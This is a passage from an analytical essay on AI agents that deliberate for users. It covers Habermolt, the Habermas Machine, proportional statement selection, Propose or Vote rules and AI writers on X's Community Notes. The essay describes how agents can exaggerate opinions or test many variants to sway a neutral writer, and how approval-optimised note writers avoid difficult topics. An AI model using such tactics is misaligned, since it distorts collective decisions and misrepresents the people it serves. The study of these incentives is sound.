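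Jang and colleagues came closer to the question by comparing agents' answers with those of real people. They gave GPT-6-sol the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and asked it to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. With no profile, the model's answers differed from the survey results by an average of 41 percentage points. Adding age, sex, education and region reduced the error to 30 points, and adding a full life story brought it to 31. When the agents answered the original questionnaires, two agents with the same demographic traits chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents.

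These profiles were invented, whereas a Habermolt memory records what a real user has said. Jang and colleagues also built 498 agents from the records of people surveyed for a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Of the real participants who took a side, 57% wanted to resume, compared with 29% to 89% of the agents, depending on the model. The records held only five facts about each person, such as occupation and party, so these agents had much less to go on than Habermolt's do. When the researchers gave the agents their respondents' actual answers, the final results came closer to the real ones, mostly because the agents took the side they were given. This fits with the more varied opinions that followed Habermolt's topic interviews. General knowledge of a user seems to be a poor substitute for the user's answer to the question at hand.

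Agents that start from people's answers may not reach the same outcome as those people once they interact. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle, with one agent for each person's initial answer. In a follow-up check covering 98 of the groups, the agents reached full agreement more often than the people, by 34.0 percentage points for models in chat mode and 43.9 for models in reasoning mode. This is another case of agents converging without any contest between authors, though the size of the gap may not carry over to policy questions, which don't have a correct answer as the puzzle does.

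If default views explain the sameness on Habermolt, separating the roles would do little to reduce it, because a separate writer would work from the same opinions and agents with the same habits would rank the results. Default views could also help explain the comparison's result. When most opinions in a deliberation are close together, a common-ground statement suits nearly all the agents, and 15 statements aimed at different coalitions have few real coalitions to appeal to.

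### What users corrected

Users are in the best position to tell whether an agent has replaced their view, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Low and Duys observe that people won't check on their agents if the deliberation changes nothing that matters to them. They warn that an agent nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

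The few corrections help show what agents get wrong. Low and colleagues examined 15 complaints in which users told their agents what to change. About half followed an email that pointed users to the contributions most likely to misrepresent them, so the complaints probably overstate how often users would object unprompted. The complaints came from 12 separate exchanges, of which nine ended with the user saving a new version and three with the user giving up.

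Several users thought their agents had been too absolute. One changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always expose" to "generally expose", with narrow exceptions for national security. Other users wanted to add a position their agent had left out, and one user couldn't follow the expert prose and asked for something simpler.

An agent that softened its user's view to please rivals would draw the opposite complaint, that it had conceded too much. Habermolt's opinion prompt would be expected to produce overstatement, because it forbids hedging and tells the agent not to present both sides. There are few cases, and the opinions aren't part of the contest, so the complaints can't rule out that agents soften candidate statements. But they do suggest that the prompt caused more of the misrepresentation users noticed than competition did.

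Correcting an agent was sometimes hard. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its new draft but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user abandoned the exchange. In two of the nine saved versions, users had made substantial changes by hand because the agent's redraft still didn't cover what they thought. A correction usually updates the agent's memory, which affects later deliberations, but Habermolt does not apply it to earlier ones where the agent made the same mistake.

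### Later studies

Researchers have since built other systems in which agents represent people, but there still seems to be no test that changes only the roles. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses separate roles throughout. A mediator model writes several candidate statements from the positions of agents that stand in for lawmakers, and the agents rate how well each statement represents them. The statement with the highest average rating goes forward to the next round.

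The closest follow-up is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Agents interviewed the people they represented and then discussed a policy, while a neutral model wrote and revised a single draft. The agents neither wrote candidate statements nor ranked them, so the study can't measure the effect of combining those roles. It does provide another example of agents agreeing easily when there are no competing authors. In 1,000 simulated deliberations about how to govern swarms of AI agents, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people they represented were readily satisfied with the text.

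To create real disagreement, Anthis and colleagues switched to a task in which agents divided a fixed budget among four priorities. They measured a simulated person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one that person had wanted beforehand. In 5,947 deliberations, people gained influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly.

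In a further experiment, 746 real participants took part in budget discussions and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single model wrote the policy from interviews alone. A neutral model wrote the policy in all three cases, so these ratings concern who speaks for a person, and users have yet to rate joint against separated roles. The results on influence suggest that separation has limits, because a user can still gain by telling an agent to push harder even when a neutral system writes the policy.

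## What happens when a neutral system does the writing?

If one system writes every candidate statement for the group, as the Habermas Machine does, no participant has a text of their own to promote. Participants still influence the result through the opinions they give the system, so they have some incentive to distort those opinions instead.

### How the Habermas Machine produces a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on small groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people. Each group considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Everyone had five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the opinions averaged 65 words. Participants never spoke to each other.

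The system then uses two language models, both adapted from Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model. The drafting model writes candidate statements from the opinions. The reward model takes one person's opinion and one draft, and predicts how much that person would agree with the draft. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person and combines the rankings with the Schulze method. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system produces each of four finalists by sampling 16 drafts and keeping only the winner. The participants rank the finalists themselves, and the system applies the Schulze method again to pick the overall winner.

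Each participant then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the originals in 64% to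 68% of choices. These 2024 results came from a model that was already dated, so they probably understate what a current system could do.

The mediators earned money when the group liked their text, so they had a motive to win. Even so, outside raters thought the mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to express the writer's own opinion. The ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the mediators' and the machine's statements summarised the group's opinions or in whether they included the minority view.

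*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The small reward model also predicted people's preferences better than a large general-purpose model did, because Tessler and colleagues had trained it on real participants' rankings. This matters for Habermolt, where a general-purpose model ranks on each user's behalf. Today's general-purpose models may have closed the gap, but nobody seems to have tested this.

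The system does not represent any individual user, but it is still optimised to produce statements that people will approve of. Tessler and colleagues trained the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly, and the reward model then selects for predicted agreement. Vague wording could therefore win here too. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges that the same approach in much larger groups might lead to short, bland statements.

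### A set of statements instead of one

Fish and colleagues' generative social choice framework also has a language model write for the group, but it produces a set of statements that represents different views in proportion to their support. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extend the framework to sets with a limit on total length. In their method, the model writes a statement that as many people as possible in a given set would support at a given level, and predicts how strongly a particular person would support a particular statement.

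Each person in effect has an equal share of the words. With a limit of 100 words and five users, each share is 20 words, so a 40-word statement needs two supporters. The method first looks for statements with very strong support. When it finds one whose supporters have enough words between them, it adds the statement, uses up the shares of as many supporters as it needs, and continues with everyone else. If it finds none, it accepts weaker support. On the social media question, the users at 0 and 2 could use their shares for one 40-word statement, the users at 9 and 10 for another, and the user at 5 for 20 words in between.

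If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the method guarantees a form of proportional representation. Whenever a statement fits within a group's share of the budget and every member supports it at or above some level, at least one member is assigned a statement they support at that level or higher. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes larger errors.

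The guarantee assumes that people write what they really think, but a user can sometimes gain by hiding part of their view. Suppose four of the five users support a 40-word statement in favour of a ban, and one of those four also wants a rule about phones in schools. If that user writes about both, the system may use their share on the ban. If they write only about phones, the system uses the shares of two of the other three supporters for the ban, and the user's own share for 20 words about phones.

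### Exaggerating what the writer reads

When the system produces a single statement, the obvious tactic is to exaggerate. Suppose a neutral writer places the statement at the average of the five users' reports, which is 5.2 if everyone is honest. To pull it all the way to 9, the user at 9 would have to report 28, since

(0 + 2 + 5 + 28 + 10) / 5 = 9.

If the writer uses the median instead, even a report of 1,000 leaves the statement at 5.

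Other users can exaggerate too. If reports must stay between 0 and 10, the user at 2 reports 0 and the user at 9 reports 10. The average is then exactly 5, and no one can improve their result by changing their report. Honest reports would average 5.2, so exaggeration does little harm in this group if everyone does it. It does more harm when only some users know to exaggerate. Opinions in free text also have no such limits. The user at 0 could answer the report of 28 with −45, bringing the average down to 0, and the user at 9 could then go higher still.

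A language model that combines opinions into a statement isn't guaranteed to behave like an average or a median of their positions. No rule fixes how far its text will move when one opinion becomes more extreme. The model might dismiss that opinion as an outlier, in which case exaggerating would backfire, or it might stretch the compromise to include it. It might also give more weight to an opinion that is longer, more confident or better argued, which neither an average nor a median would do. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far above the middle a report lies, and a model that reads the full text can't be relied on to do the same.

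*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern in its assessment of the Habermas Machine. It warns that the system relies on sincere input, that a very extreme opinion might have more influence than others, and that the system's robustness is not fully tested. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also acknowledges that the system assumes sincerity, and adds that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. AI agents could learn much faster. If the writer runs on a publicly available model, an agent could privately test a hundred versions of its user's opinion and submit the one that moves the draft furthest.

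The simulated election gives some protection against exaggeration, because a ranking records the order of a person's preferences and not their strength. Someone who claims to be at 28 ranks statements at 5, 7 and 9 in the same order as someone who is honestly at 9, so the exaggeration changes no votes. But it can change which statements are drafted. Suppose the drafting model writes three statements near the average of the reports. If everyone is honest, the drafts are at 4, 5 and 6, and the one at 5 wins. If the user at 9 reports 28, the drafts are at 8, 9 and 10, so the vote can no longer choose a statement at 5. The one at 8 wins with the votes of the users at 0, 2 and 5, and the result is 1 step from the exaggerating user's true position instead of 4.

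A system could prevent this by making sure its drafts cover the whole range of views. Tessler and colleagues only stopped the model from proposing identical drafts.

The critiques are another safeguard, since the users at 0, 2 and 5 could all object to a winner at 8. But participants can exaggerate critiques as well as opinions, and the critiques may have more influence. The Habermas Machine weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers when it worked from the opinions alone, but tended to give minority views more than their share of weight after it processed the critiques. A participant who knew this would have a reason to write as if they held a minority view.

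### Agents that argue in front of a neutral writer

The best evidence on what participants can gain from a neutral writer comes from the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues. In each deliberation, five agents each represented a simulated person, or persona, and sent one message per round. After each round, a separate model, the Policy Writer, proposed how to divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and payment for people whose data companies use.

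The researchers randomly varied what the personas told their agents to do. To measure how similar the final budget was to the one a persona wanted, they added up the differences across the four priorities, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. If a persona wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

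The agents in the main experiment ran on models from five companies. Personas had more influence when they spoke later, wrote longer messages, cooperated less or made numerical demands. Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,000 deliberations in which all the agents ran on Gemini models, and the same factors mattered. The appendix gives the size of each effect.

| Change | Effect on similarity, in percentage points |
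|---|---|
| Messages 10 words longer | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative, on a scale of 1 to 10 | +0.34 |
| Speaking one place later, out of five | +0.44 |
| Asking for the persona's own percentages instead of giving no numbers | +2.45 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages instead of giving no numbers | +2.12 |
| One step more analytical, on a scale of 1 to 10 | −0.01 (not significant) |

These effects are small in points but large compared with the benefit of taking part at all. The final budget had an average similarity of 75.0 to the budget of a persona in the group, and 68.8 to that of a persona in a different group on the same topic. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points. If the effect of length is steady, an agent that writes 100 words per message instead of 5 gains about 3.4 points, more than half as much. Longer messages may contain better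 reasons, but a rule that took only the five preferred budgets as input would ignore message length.

In the Gemini version, honest numbers no longer had a significant advantage over exaggerated ones, though exaggeration still did not do better. This is encouraging, but the design may have favoured honest agents. Personas who wanted to exaggerate told their agents to wait for the first draft and then ask for more than the persona wanted. If a persona wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the agent was to demand 100%. Personas who gave plain numbers did not ask their agents to wait. All the agents also had standing instructions not to attribute unexpressed views to their persona, which may have softened the exaggerated demands. The budget format also capped exaggeration at 100%, a limit that doesn't apply to demands in a written policy.

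The Policy Writer's instructions probably affected which tactics worked. It had to write a policy that reflected what the representatives had said, but its prompt didn't explain how to weigh one representative against another. After the first draft, it had to keep making substantial changes, usually of at least ten percentage points to one priority, unless the group clearly favoured the current version. That rule might benefit an agent that was still objecting more than one that had said it was satisfied. With a different prompt, cooperative agents might have done better.

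Anthis and colleagues' experiment with 746 people can't show whether exaggerating on behalf of real users works, because the researchers instructed the participants' agents to be honest. They did vary how cooperative each agent was, and participants with less cooperative agents were more inclined to prefer being represented by an agent to joining the discussion themselves. One participant whose agent had been too accommodating felt that it had been "steamrolled". Yet 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a process. These results suggest that people may want a forceful agent for themselves but more restrained agents for everyone else.

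Participants rated the process with agents about as fair as direct discussion, and fairer than the version in which a single model interviewed everyone and then wrote the policy alone. The single-model version avoids the problem of pushy agents because it has no agents, but participants liked it least. They seem to value having an advocate, even though an advocate's behavior can sway a neutral writer.

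### One writer for every option

A neutral writer removes several of the problems that arise when the same agents write and rank statements. Users' agents have no statements of their own, so they have no reason to rank rivals low to protect one, and they can't submit copies or hold a statement back. They can still misreport their rankings to get a better result for their users, as agents could in the burying example.

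The drawback of a neutral writer is that a single system decides what the group can choose from. On Habermolt, if nobody has written a statement at 5, the agent for the user at 5 can add one. A user of the Habermas Machine can only criticise the winner and hope that the next drafts are better. The choice of drafts can also change which of two existing statements wins, as when adding C changed the winner from A to B in the nine-agent example. Any participant might do that when the same agents write and rank, but with a neutral writer only the company or institution that runs it can, by changing the prompt, the training data or the number of drafts.

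A model's defaults can have a similar effect even when the operator doesn't intend it. In Anthis and colleagues' earlier experiment, where agents discussed rules for swarms of AI agents, 916 of the 1,000 final policies required human approval for some kind of action. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time and in another group's policy 69% of the time. The writer did respond to each group, but much of what the personas wanted would have appeared anyway. The writer may not account for all of this sameness, since language models also played the personas and their representatives.

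Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that both the Habermas Machine and generative social choice can give the language model control of the agenda. A fair vote can't correct for an unfair selection of drafts. Their alternative builds fairness into the writing itself by giving each participant a model that represents their opinion and scores every possible next word or word fragment. The system then searches for the text that scores best with whichever participant likes it least.

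In their illustration, one participant wants solar energy and the other nuclear. "Go nuclear" scores 0.20 with the first and 0.60 with the second. A text about investing in clean energy "with a diverse portfolio" scores 0.56 and 0.63. It wins because its lower score, 0.56, is higher than the 0.20 for "Go nuclear". In their tests, this kind of search produced statements that did better for the least satisfied participant than the Habermas Machine's statements did.

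This makes the selection easier to inspect, but a general language model proposes the words that the participants' models score, so its defaults still limit the options. A rule that serves the least satisfied person may also be easier to exploit. On the line, such a rule puts the statement halfway between the lowest and highest reports. With honest reports that is 5, but the user at 9 could pull it to 9 by reporting 18, whereas under an average they would have to report 28.

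Other critics object to the goal of these systems. Zaghouani (2026) summarises several of them in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views through discussion. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data and the voting rule already contain a view of what deliberation is for. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) doubt that a group has a single will for a system to discover, because several reasonable summaries are possible and which one a group gets depends on the design. They would use such summaries to guide further discussion, and they warn against using them to make binding decisions.

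*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* accepts much of this. It describes the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, revise, and approve or reject. It suggests showing participants the rankings the system predicts for them so they can correct mistakes. It also defends the lack of direct contact between participants, arguing that people may be more candid when nobody else is watching.

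These replies are reasonable for a group of five people who have set aside an hour. They are less convincing when agents act for their users, because the safeguard is a person who, like most Habermolt users, may never correct anything. Low and colleagues built Habermolt partly because systems like the Habermas Machine still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

Zaghouani proposes checks that would make a neutral writer easier to hold to account. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, up to three times per round, and people would have to ratify the final text. Participants with minority views would get extra challenges, which would again give people a reason to present themselves as a minority. The system would trace where a clause came from by removing one person's contribution, rewriting the text and checking whether the clause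 disappeared.

Zaghouani's paper is a blueprint, so nobody yet knows how well these checks work. The removal test could easily be adapted to measure the effect of exaggeration. An operator could replace one opinion with a more extreme version, leave the others unchanged and measure how far the statement shifts. Repeating this many times, with opinions of different lengths and in different orders, would show which tactics sway a particular writer before any user's agent can discover them.

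## What if each agent may write or rank, but not both?

With a neutral writer, participants never write a text that the group could adopt. A milder way to separate the roles is to let participants write if they give up their vote. In *Propose or Vote* (2025), Gersbach works out how people would behave under such a rule.

Each member first chooses whether to propose or to vote, and the proposers then write their proposals. If there is only one proposal, it takes effect without a vote. If there are two or more, the procedure draws two at random and the voters choose between them by majority, with a coin toss to settle ties. If nobody proposes, the group adopts the preferred position of a randomly chosen member.

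Under this rule, no voter has their own statement to protect. Burying a rival, which means ranking it insincerely low, doesn't work either, because the ballot has only two options. Members can still influence the result through what they write and by choosing whether to write.

### One proposer and four voters

Gersbach assumes that members' positions lie on a line and that everyone knows them. He proves that if the number of members is odd, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes. In the example of users at 0, 2, 5, 9 and 10, the agent for the user at 5 proposes 5, the other four choose to vote, and 5 takes effect unopposed.

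The user at 5 gets exactly what they want. If their agent voted instead, there would be no proposals, and the randomly drawn position would be 3.4 steps from 5 on average. The agent for the user at 9 can't improve its result by proposing 8, because it would give up its vote and 5 would win by two votes to one among the users at 0, 2 and 10. Any other proposal above 5 would lose by the same vote.

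The median position can lose to a rival, contrary to a claim in Gersbach's proof. If the agent for the user at 9 proposed 4, it would win, because the users at 0 and 2 prefer 4 to 5 and the user at 9 would no longer have a vote against it. An agent with an outcome motive would gain nothing from this win, so the equilibrium survives, but an agent with a win motive might well propose 4. On Habermolt, where every agent ranks, a statement at 4 would lose to one at 5, so taking votes away from authors can make a good compromise easier to beat.

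In most other arrangements, some agent would do better to switch roles. If only the agent for the user at 9 proposed, the agent for the user at 5 would do better to propose as well, and would win with the votes of the users at 0 and 2. Gersbach also argues that there can't be exactly two proposers, since the loser could vote instead without being worse off. This assumes that the other proposal would stay the same. If the agents for the users at 2 and 9 both propose, each has to move towards 5 to win the vote of the user at 5. If the agent for the user at 9 voted instead, the agent for the user at 2 would be the only proposer and could have 2 adopted without a vote. So both may have a reason to keep proposing, though the result is still 5.

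### When the extremes propose

An even number of members causes more trouble, as in Gersbach's example with members at −4, −3, 3 and 4. In one equilibrium, the two middle members propose −3 and 3, and a coin toss decides. In another, the two extreme members propose −4 and 4, the two middle members vote for different proposals, and a coin toss again decides.

The extreme members don't moderate because doing so would increase their expected loss, which Gersbach measures by the squared distance from the result. For the member at −4, the result is 4 half the time, which is 8 steps away, so the expected loss is half of 64, or 32. If this member voted instead, 4 would take effect unopposed and the loss would be 64. Winning over the voter at 3 would require moving the proposal as far as 2, for a loss of 36.

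Neither moderate can fix this alone by proposing instead of voting. As a voter, the member at −3 has an expected loss of 25. If it proposed −3, the only voter left would be the member at 3, who prefers 4 to either negative proposal. The proposal at 4 would then win two of the three possible draws, and the expected loss for the member at −3 would rise to about 33. Both moderates therefore keep voting and have to choose between the extreme proposals.

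Gersbach's remedy adds a machine with a randomly drawn position as an extra voter when the number of members is even. The group also votes on all the proposals in a series of knockout rounds, so the one closest to the median voter always wins. A member whose proposal would lose then has no reason to give up their vote to make it, and Gersbach concludes that in the only equilibrium, only the median member proposes.

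However, the artificial voter may be the median, and it can't propose. If its position in this example were 1 and one member from each side proposed, the proposal closer to 1 would win. The group's decision would then depend on a randomly chosen position that represents nobody's view.

### Proposers who keep their votes

Proposers can have an incentive to moderate even when they keep their vote. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2024) study a procedure in which everyone votes in every round. Each round, a randomly drawn member proposes an alternative to the current winner, and the group chooses between the two. Only the winner of the last round takes effect.

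Suppose there are two rounds, the current position is 2, and the first draw picks the user at 9. That user's agent could propose 7, which beats 2. If the second draw picks the user at 0 or 2, that user's agent would propose 3, which ties with 7 and wins because ties go to the new proposal. The agent for the user at 5 would propose 5, and the agents for the users at 9 and 10 would leave 7 in place. If each user is equally likely to be drawn, the result is on average 4 steps from the user at 9.

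If the agent proposes 5 in the first round, the result is also 4 steps away, but it's certain, because nothing can replace 5 later. Gersbach and Valkanova measure loss by squared distance, which makes a large miss disproportionately bad. The expected loss is 19.2 from proposing 7 and 16 from proposing 5, so the agent proposes 5 to avoid the risk of a larger miss.

They find that this holds fairly generally. Before the last round, a proposer offers the median unless the distribution of views is lopsided and both the proposer and the current winner are far out on the same side. Under their assumptions, six rounds reach the median with probability at least 96.8%.

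Their model has infinitely many voters, so a proposer's vote never changes the result, but in a Habermolt deliberation with 17 agents it sometimes would. Still, agents on Habermolt face a similar threat from statements that others add later.

### Statements that don't fit on a line

Both papers are theoretical, and their results depend on conditions that written statements may not meet. Under Propose or Vote, the agent for the median user has to know its user is the median. Agents that can read each other's opinions might make a reasonable guess about who that is, but if they all guess that someone else's user is the median, nobody proposes and the group gets a random position.

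If too many agents propose, the best statement may never reach a vote. With 15 proposals, each has a 2 in 15 chance of making the two-statement ballot. The knockout version solves this but takes 14 votes. Habermolt gets all these comparisons from one set of rankings.

Statements that cover several issues may also form a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the procedure draws two of the three, the draw determines the winner. In a knockout, the statement that sits out the first vote wins. If the first vote is between A and B, for example, A wins and then loses to C. Gersbach and Valkanova note that random proposers could settle such cycles by chance but leave the incentives in that case to future work.

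Gersbach knows of no real procedure that works like Propose or Vote, though some legislatures partly separate the roles. Delegates from US territories can introduce bills in the House of Representatives but can't vote on their final passage. The largest working example of separate roles for AI is on X, where the platform decides who may write and who may rank.

### AI writers on Community Notes

Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, lets AI accounts write notes but not rate them. X's documentation for these accounts covers finding posts, checking drafts and submitting notes, but describes no function for rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, add in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that an AI writer needs an account that isn't already a contributor's. The separation applies to accounts, though, so a person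 who operates an AI writer could presumably rate notes from their own account.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the main scoring formula, which is designed to pick out notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. A rating counts as 1 if the rater finds the note helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings under the formula

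predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

Here μ is the general average and i(rater) is how generous a rater is. The two f terms represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm infers from patterns of agreement. In practice, a rater's f closely follows left–right politics. The remaining term, i(note), is the helpfulness score. To appear publicly, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and an f between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks.

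For example, suppose that μ and i(rater) add up to 0.2 for every rater, and that raters have viewpoints of either −1 or +1. If everyone rates a note helpful, a score of 0.8 and a viewpoint of 0 for the note fit the ratings perfectly. If only the raters at +1 find it helpful, the best fit is a score of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for those raters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the others. The second note fails. The same values would fit if four-fifths of the raters were at +1, so a writer can't win by pleasing a majority from one side.

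The algorithm also lowers the score of a note with few ratings, as if every note began with about nine ratings that gave it no support. The first note in the example would need nine real ratings to reach 0.40. If its support were 0.6 instead of 0.8, it would need 18.

### Human contributors who do both

Human contributors can write and rate, but they must rate first. Twitter, as X was then called, introduced a Rating Impact score in 2022. New contributors begin at zero and can write once they reach five. According to Social Media Today, the score reflects how often a contributor's ratings helped identify notes that the wider group later found helpful or unhelpful. Contributors can temporarily lose the ability to write if raters repeatedly find their notes unhelpful. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reports that Twitter later extended the requirement to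 existing contributors because it had improved the notes so much.

Under this rule, agents who want to write must show that they rate well, but this may give them a reason to guess the group's verdict instead of reporting their own view.

It's less clear whether people may rate their own notes. Twitter's description refers to rating "notes written by others", which suggests that a self-rating would earn no credit, but it doesn't mention a ban. One self-rating would rarely change whether a note passes. By the formula above, an enthusiastic rating from the author could lift a note with ten ratings from 0.38 to about 0.40, but a note further from the threshold would still fail.

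Rating a rival note on the same post as unhelpful is a bigger opportunity to manipulate the outcome. The AI accounts can't do this, but raters who have written no notes can still distort the result. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

### How the AI notes compare

The R Street Institute analysed every note written between September 2025 and March 2026. AI accounts, 24 in all, wrote 31,464 of them, and raters found 18.0% of these helpful enough to show, compared with 8.9% of the 392,451 human notes. Among the minority of notes that received a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones helpful enough to show.

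Human contributors can write about any post, but AI accounts choose from posts that users have already flagged, so the two groups were not writing about the same posts. For a closer comparison, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026, using one model to gather evidence and another to write the note. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

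| | R Street: AI | R Street: human | Li and Bakker: AI | Li and Bakker: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 31,464 | 392,451 | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Found helpful and shown | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Found unhelpful | 2.3% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% | 42.5% | 26.0% |

The human notes on these posts succeeded twice as often as human notes in general, which suggests that much of the AI accounts' lead in R Street's figures comes from the choice of posts.

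Li and Bakker think their result is biased against the AI notes, because these usually came later. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and the scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings. In the individual ratings, the AI notes did better than the human notes with raters across the political spectrum. The advantage was about ten percentage points among raters in the centre and smaller among those on the right.

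They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been shown was not statistically significant. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them equal ratings 71% of the time. Otherwise, they preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time.

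AI notes seem at least as good as human ones, though any advantage is modest. But neither evaluation can show whether separating the roles contributed to this, because the AI writers also differ from the human ones in speed, sources and style. A proper test would let some AI writers rate other notes and compare them with similar AI writers that can't.

### Writing for the raters

X's rules give AI writers a much more explicit reason to win than Habermolt's prompts do. An AI account's daily limit on notes depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by the total. An account with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

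Miller and colleagues built their own AI system, the Community Writer, to satisfy raters at every stage. They trained one of its writing models on what people had previously found helpful. Another model blocks drafts that it predicts raters won't like. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

El and Zou's experiment suggests that this kind of training could encourage false claims, but there is no clear sign of that so far. In Li and Bakker's study, critics called the AI notes incorrect about as often as the human ones, and the AI cited sources with better records for accuracy. Raters were also less likely to find its notes argumentative or biased. Writers may use neutral language and good sources, rather than make things up, because they need to satisfy both political sides. However, these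 findings mostly reflect raters' impressions, and neither evaluation independently checked whether the notes were true.

There is better evidence that pursuing approval affects what AI systems write about. R Street found that 22.2% of AI notes on celebrities and entertainment succeeded, compared with 13.2% on war and conflict. An operator who wants a larger quota therefore has a reason to avoid subjects where corrections may matter most.

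The Community Writer filters out posts where it predicts it will fail. In June 2026, the largest feed of candidate posts included 73.4% of the posts that ended up with a helpful human note. Filtering reduced this to 55.8%, which means the system removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed where a person went on to succeed. Human writers can fill these gaps, but if AI systems wrote all the statements in a deliberation, there would be nobody to write the difficult ones.

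The Community Writer also shows that separating the roles can bring back the drawback of a single neutral writer. Raters still decide which notes appear, but one organisation now drafts most of the notes they approve. In the seven months R Street studied, all the AI accounts together wrote 13.9% of the helpful notes. By June 2026, the Community Writer alone was writing 52%.

### More notes than people can rate

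X has too few volunteers to rate all the notes. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it, but 54% of the undecided notes in Miller and colleagues' data had fewer. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met the other main criteria and found that 33.7% had enough support on average but too few ratings. Many of these notes will never get enough ratings, since 44.3% of those at least 180 days old had received no more from established raters after the first day.

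AI writers add notes to the queue, but they need fewer ratings for each helpful note. R Street counted 304 ratings for each helpful AI note and 908 for each helpful human one. The Community Writer produced 52% of the helpful notes with 22% of all ratings, partly because it deletes weak notes early. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day grew by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. The shortage of ratings has therefore reduced the benefit of extra writing but not eliminated it.

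Laprevotte proposes requiring less evidence before X publishes a note. Under this rule, X could publish a note whose ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes it had already published. The measures include support and opposition from each political side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule approved 75.4% of those X had shown and 35,945 others. Raters chosen to reflect the wider population judged these additions about as good as the notes that only X's method had approved.

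The R Street Institute suggests using AI raters that are clearly labelled and given less weight than human raters. Several models could represent different political views and do a first round of sorting. This would ease the shortage of raters, but self-preference could return if the rating and writing models came from the same family.

Habermolt wouldn't face the same shortage if it separated the roles, because its agents can rank a long list of statements without getting tired. But it would lack the main safeguard in Community Notes, which is that people read and judge the AI's text themselves.

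## Can agents keep both roles if no one can affect the fate of their own statement?

The simplest way to stop agents from voting for themselves is to ignore each agent's ranking of its own statement. Under the Schulze method, an author would then cast no vote in contests involving its own statement but would still vote in all the others.

The nine agents from the burying example show why this isn't enough. Suppose three of them wrote A, B and C, and each wrote the statement its user likes best. Two authors now sit out each contest, which leaves seven votes.

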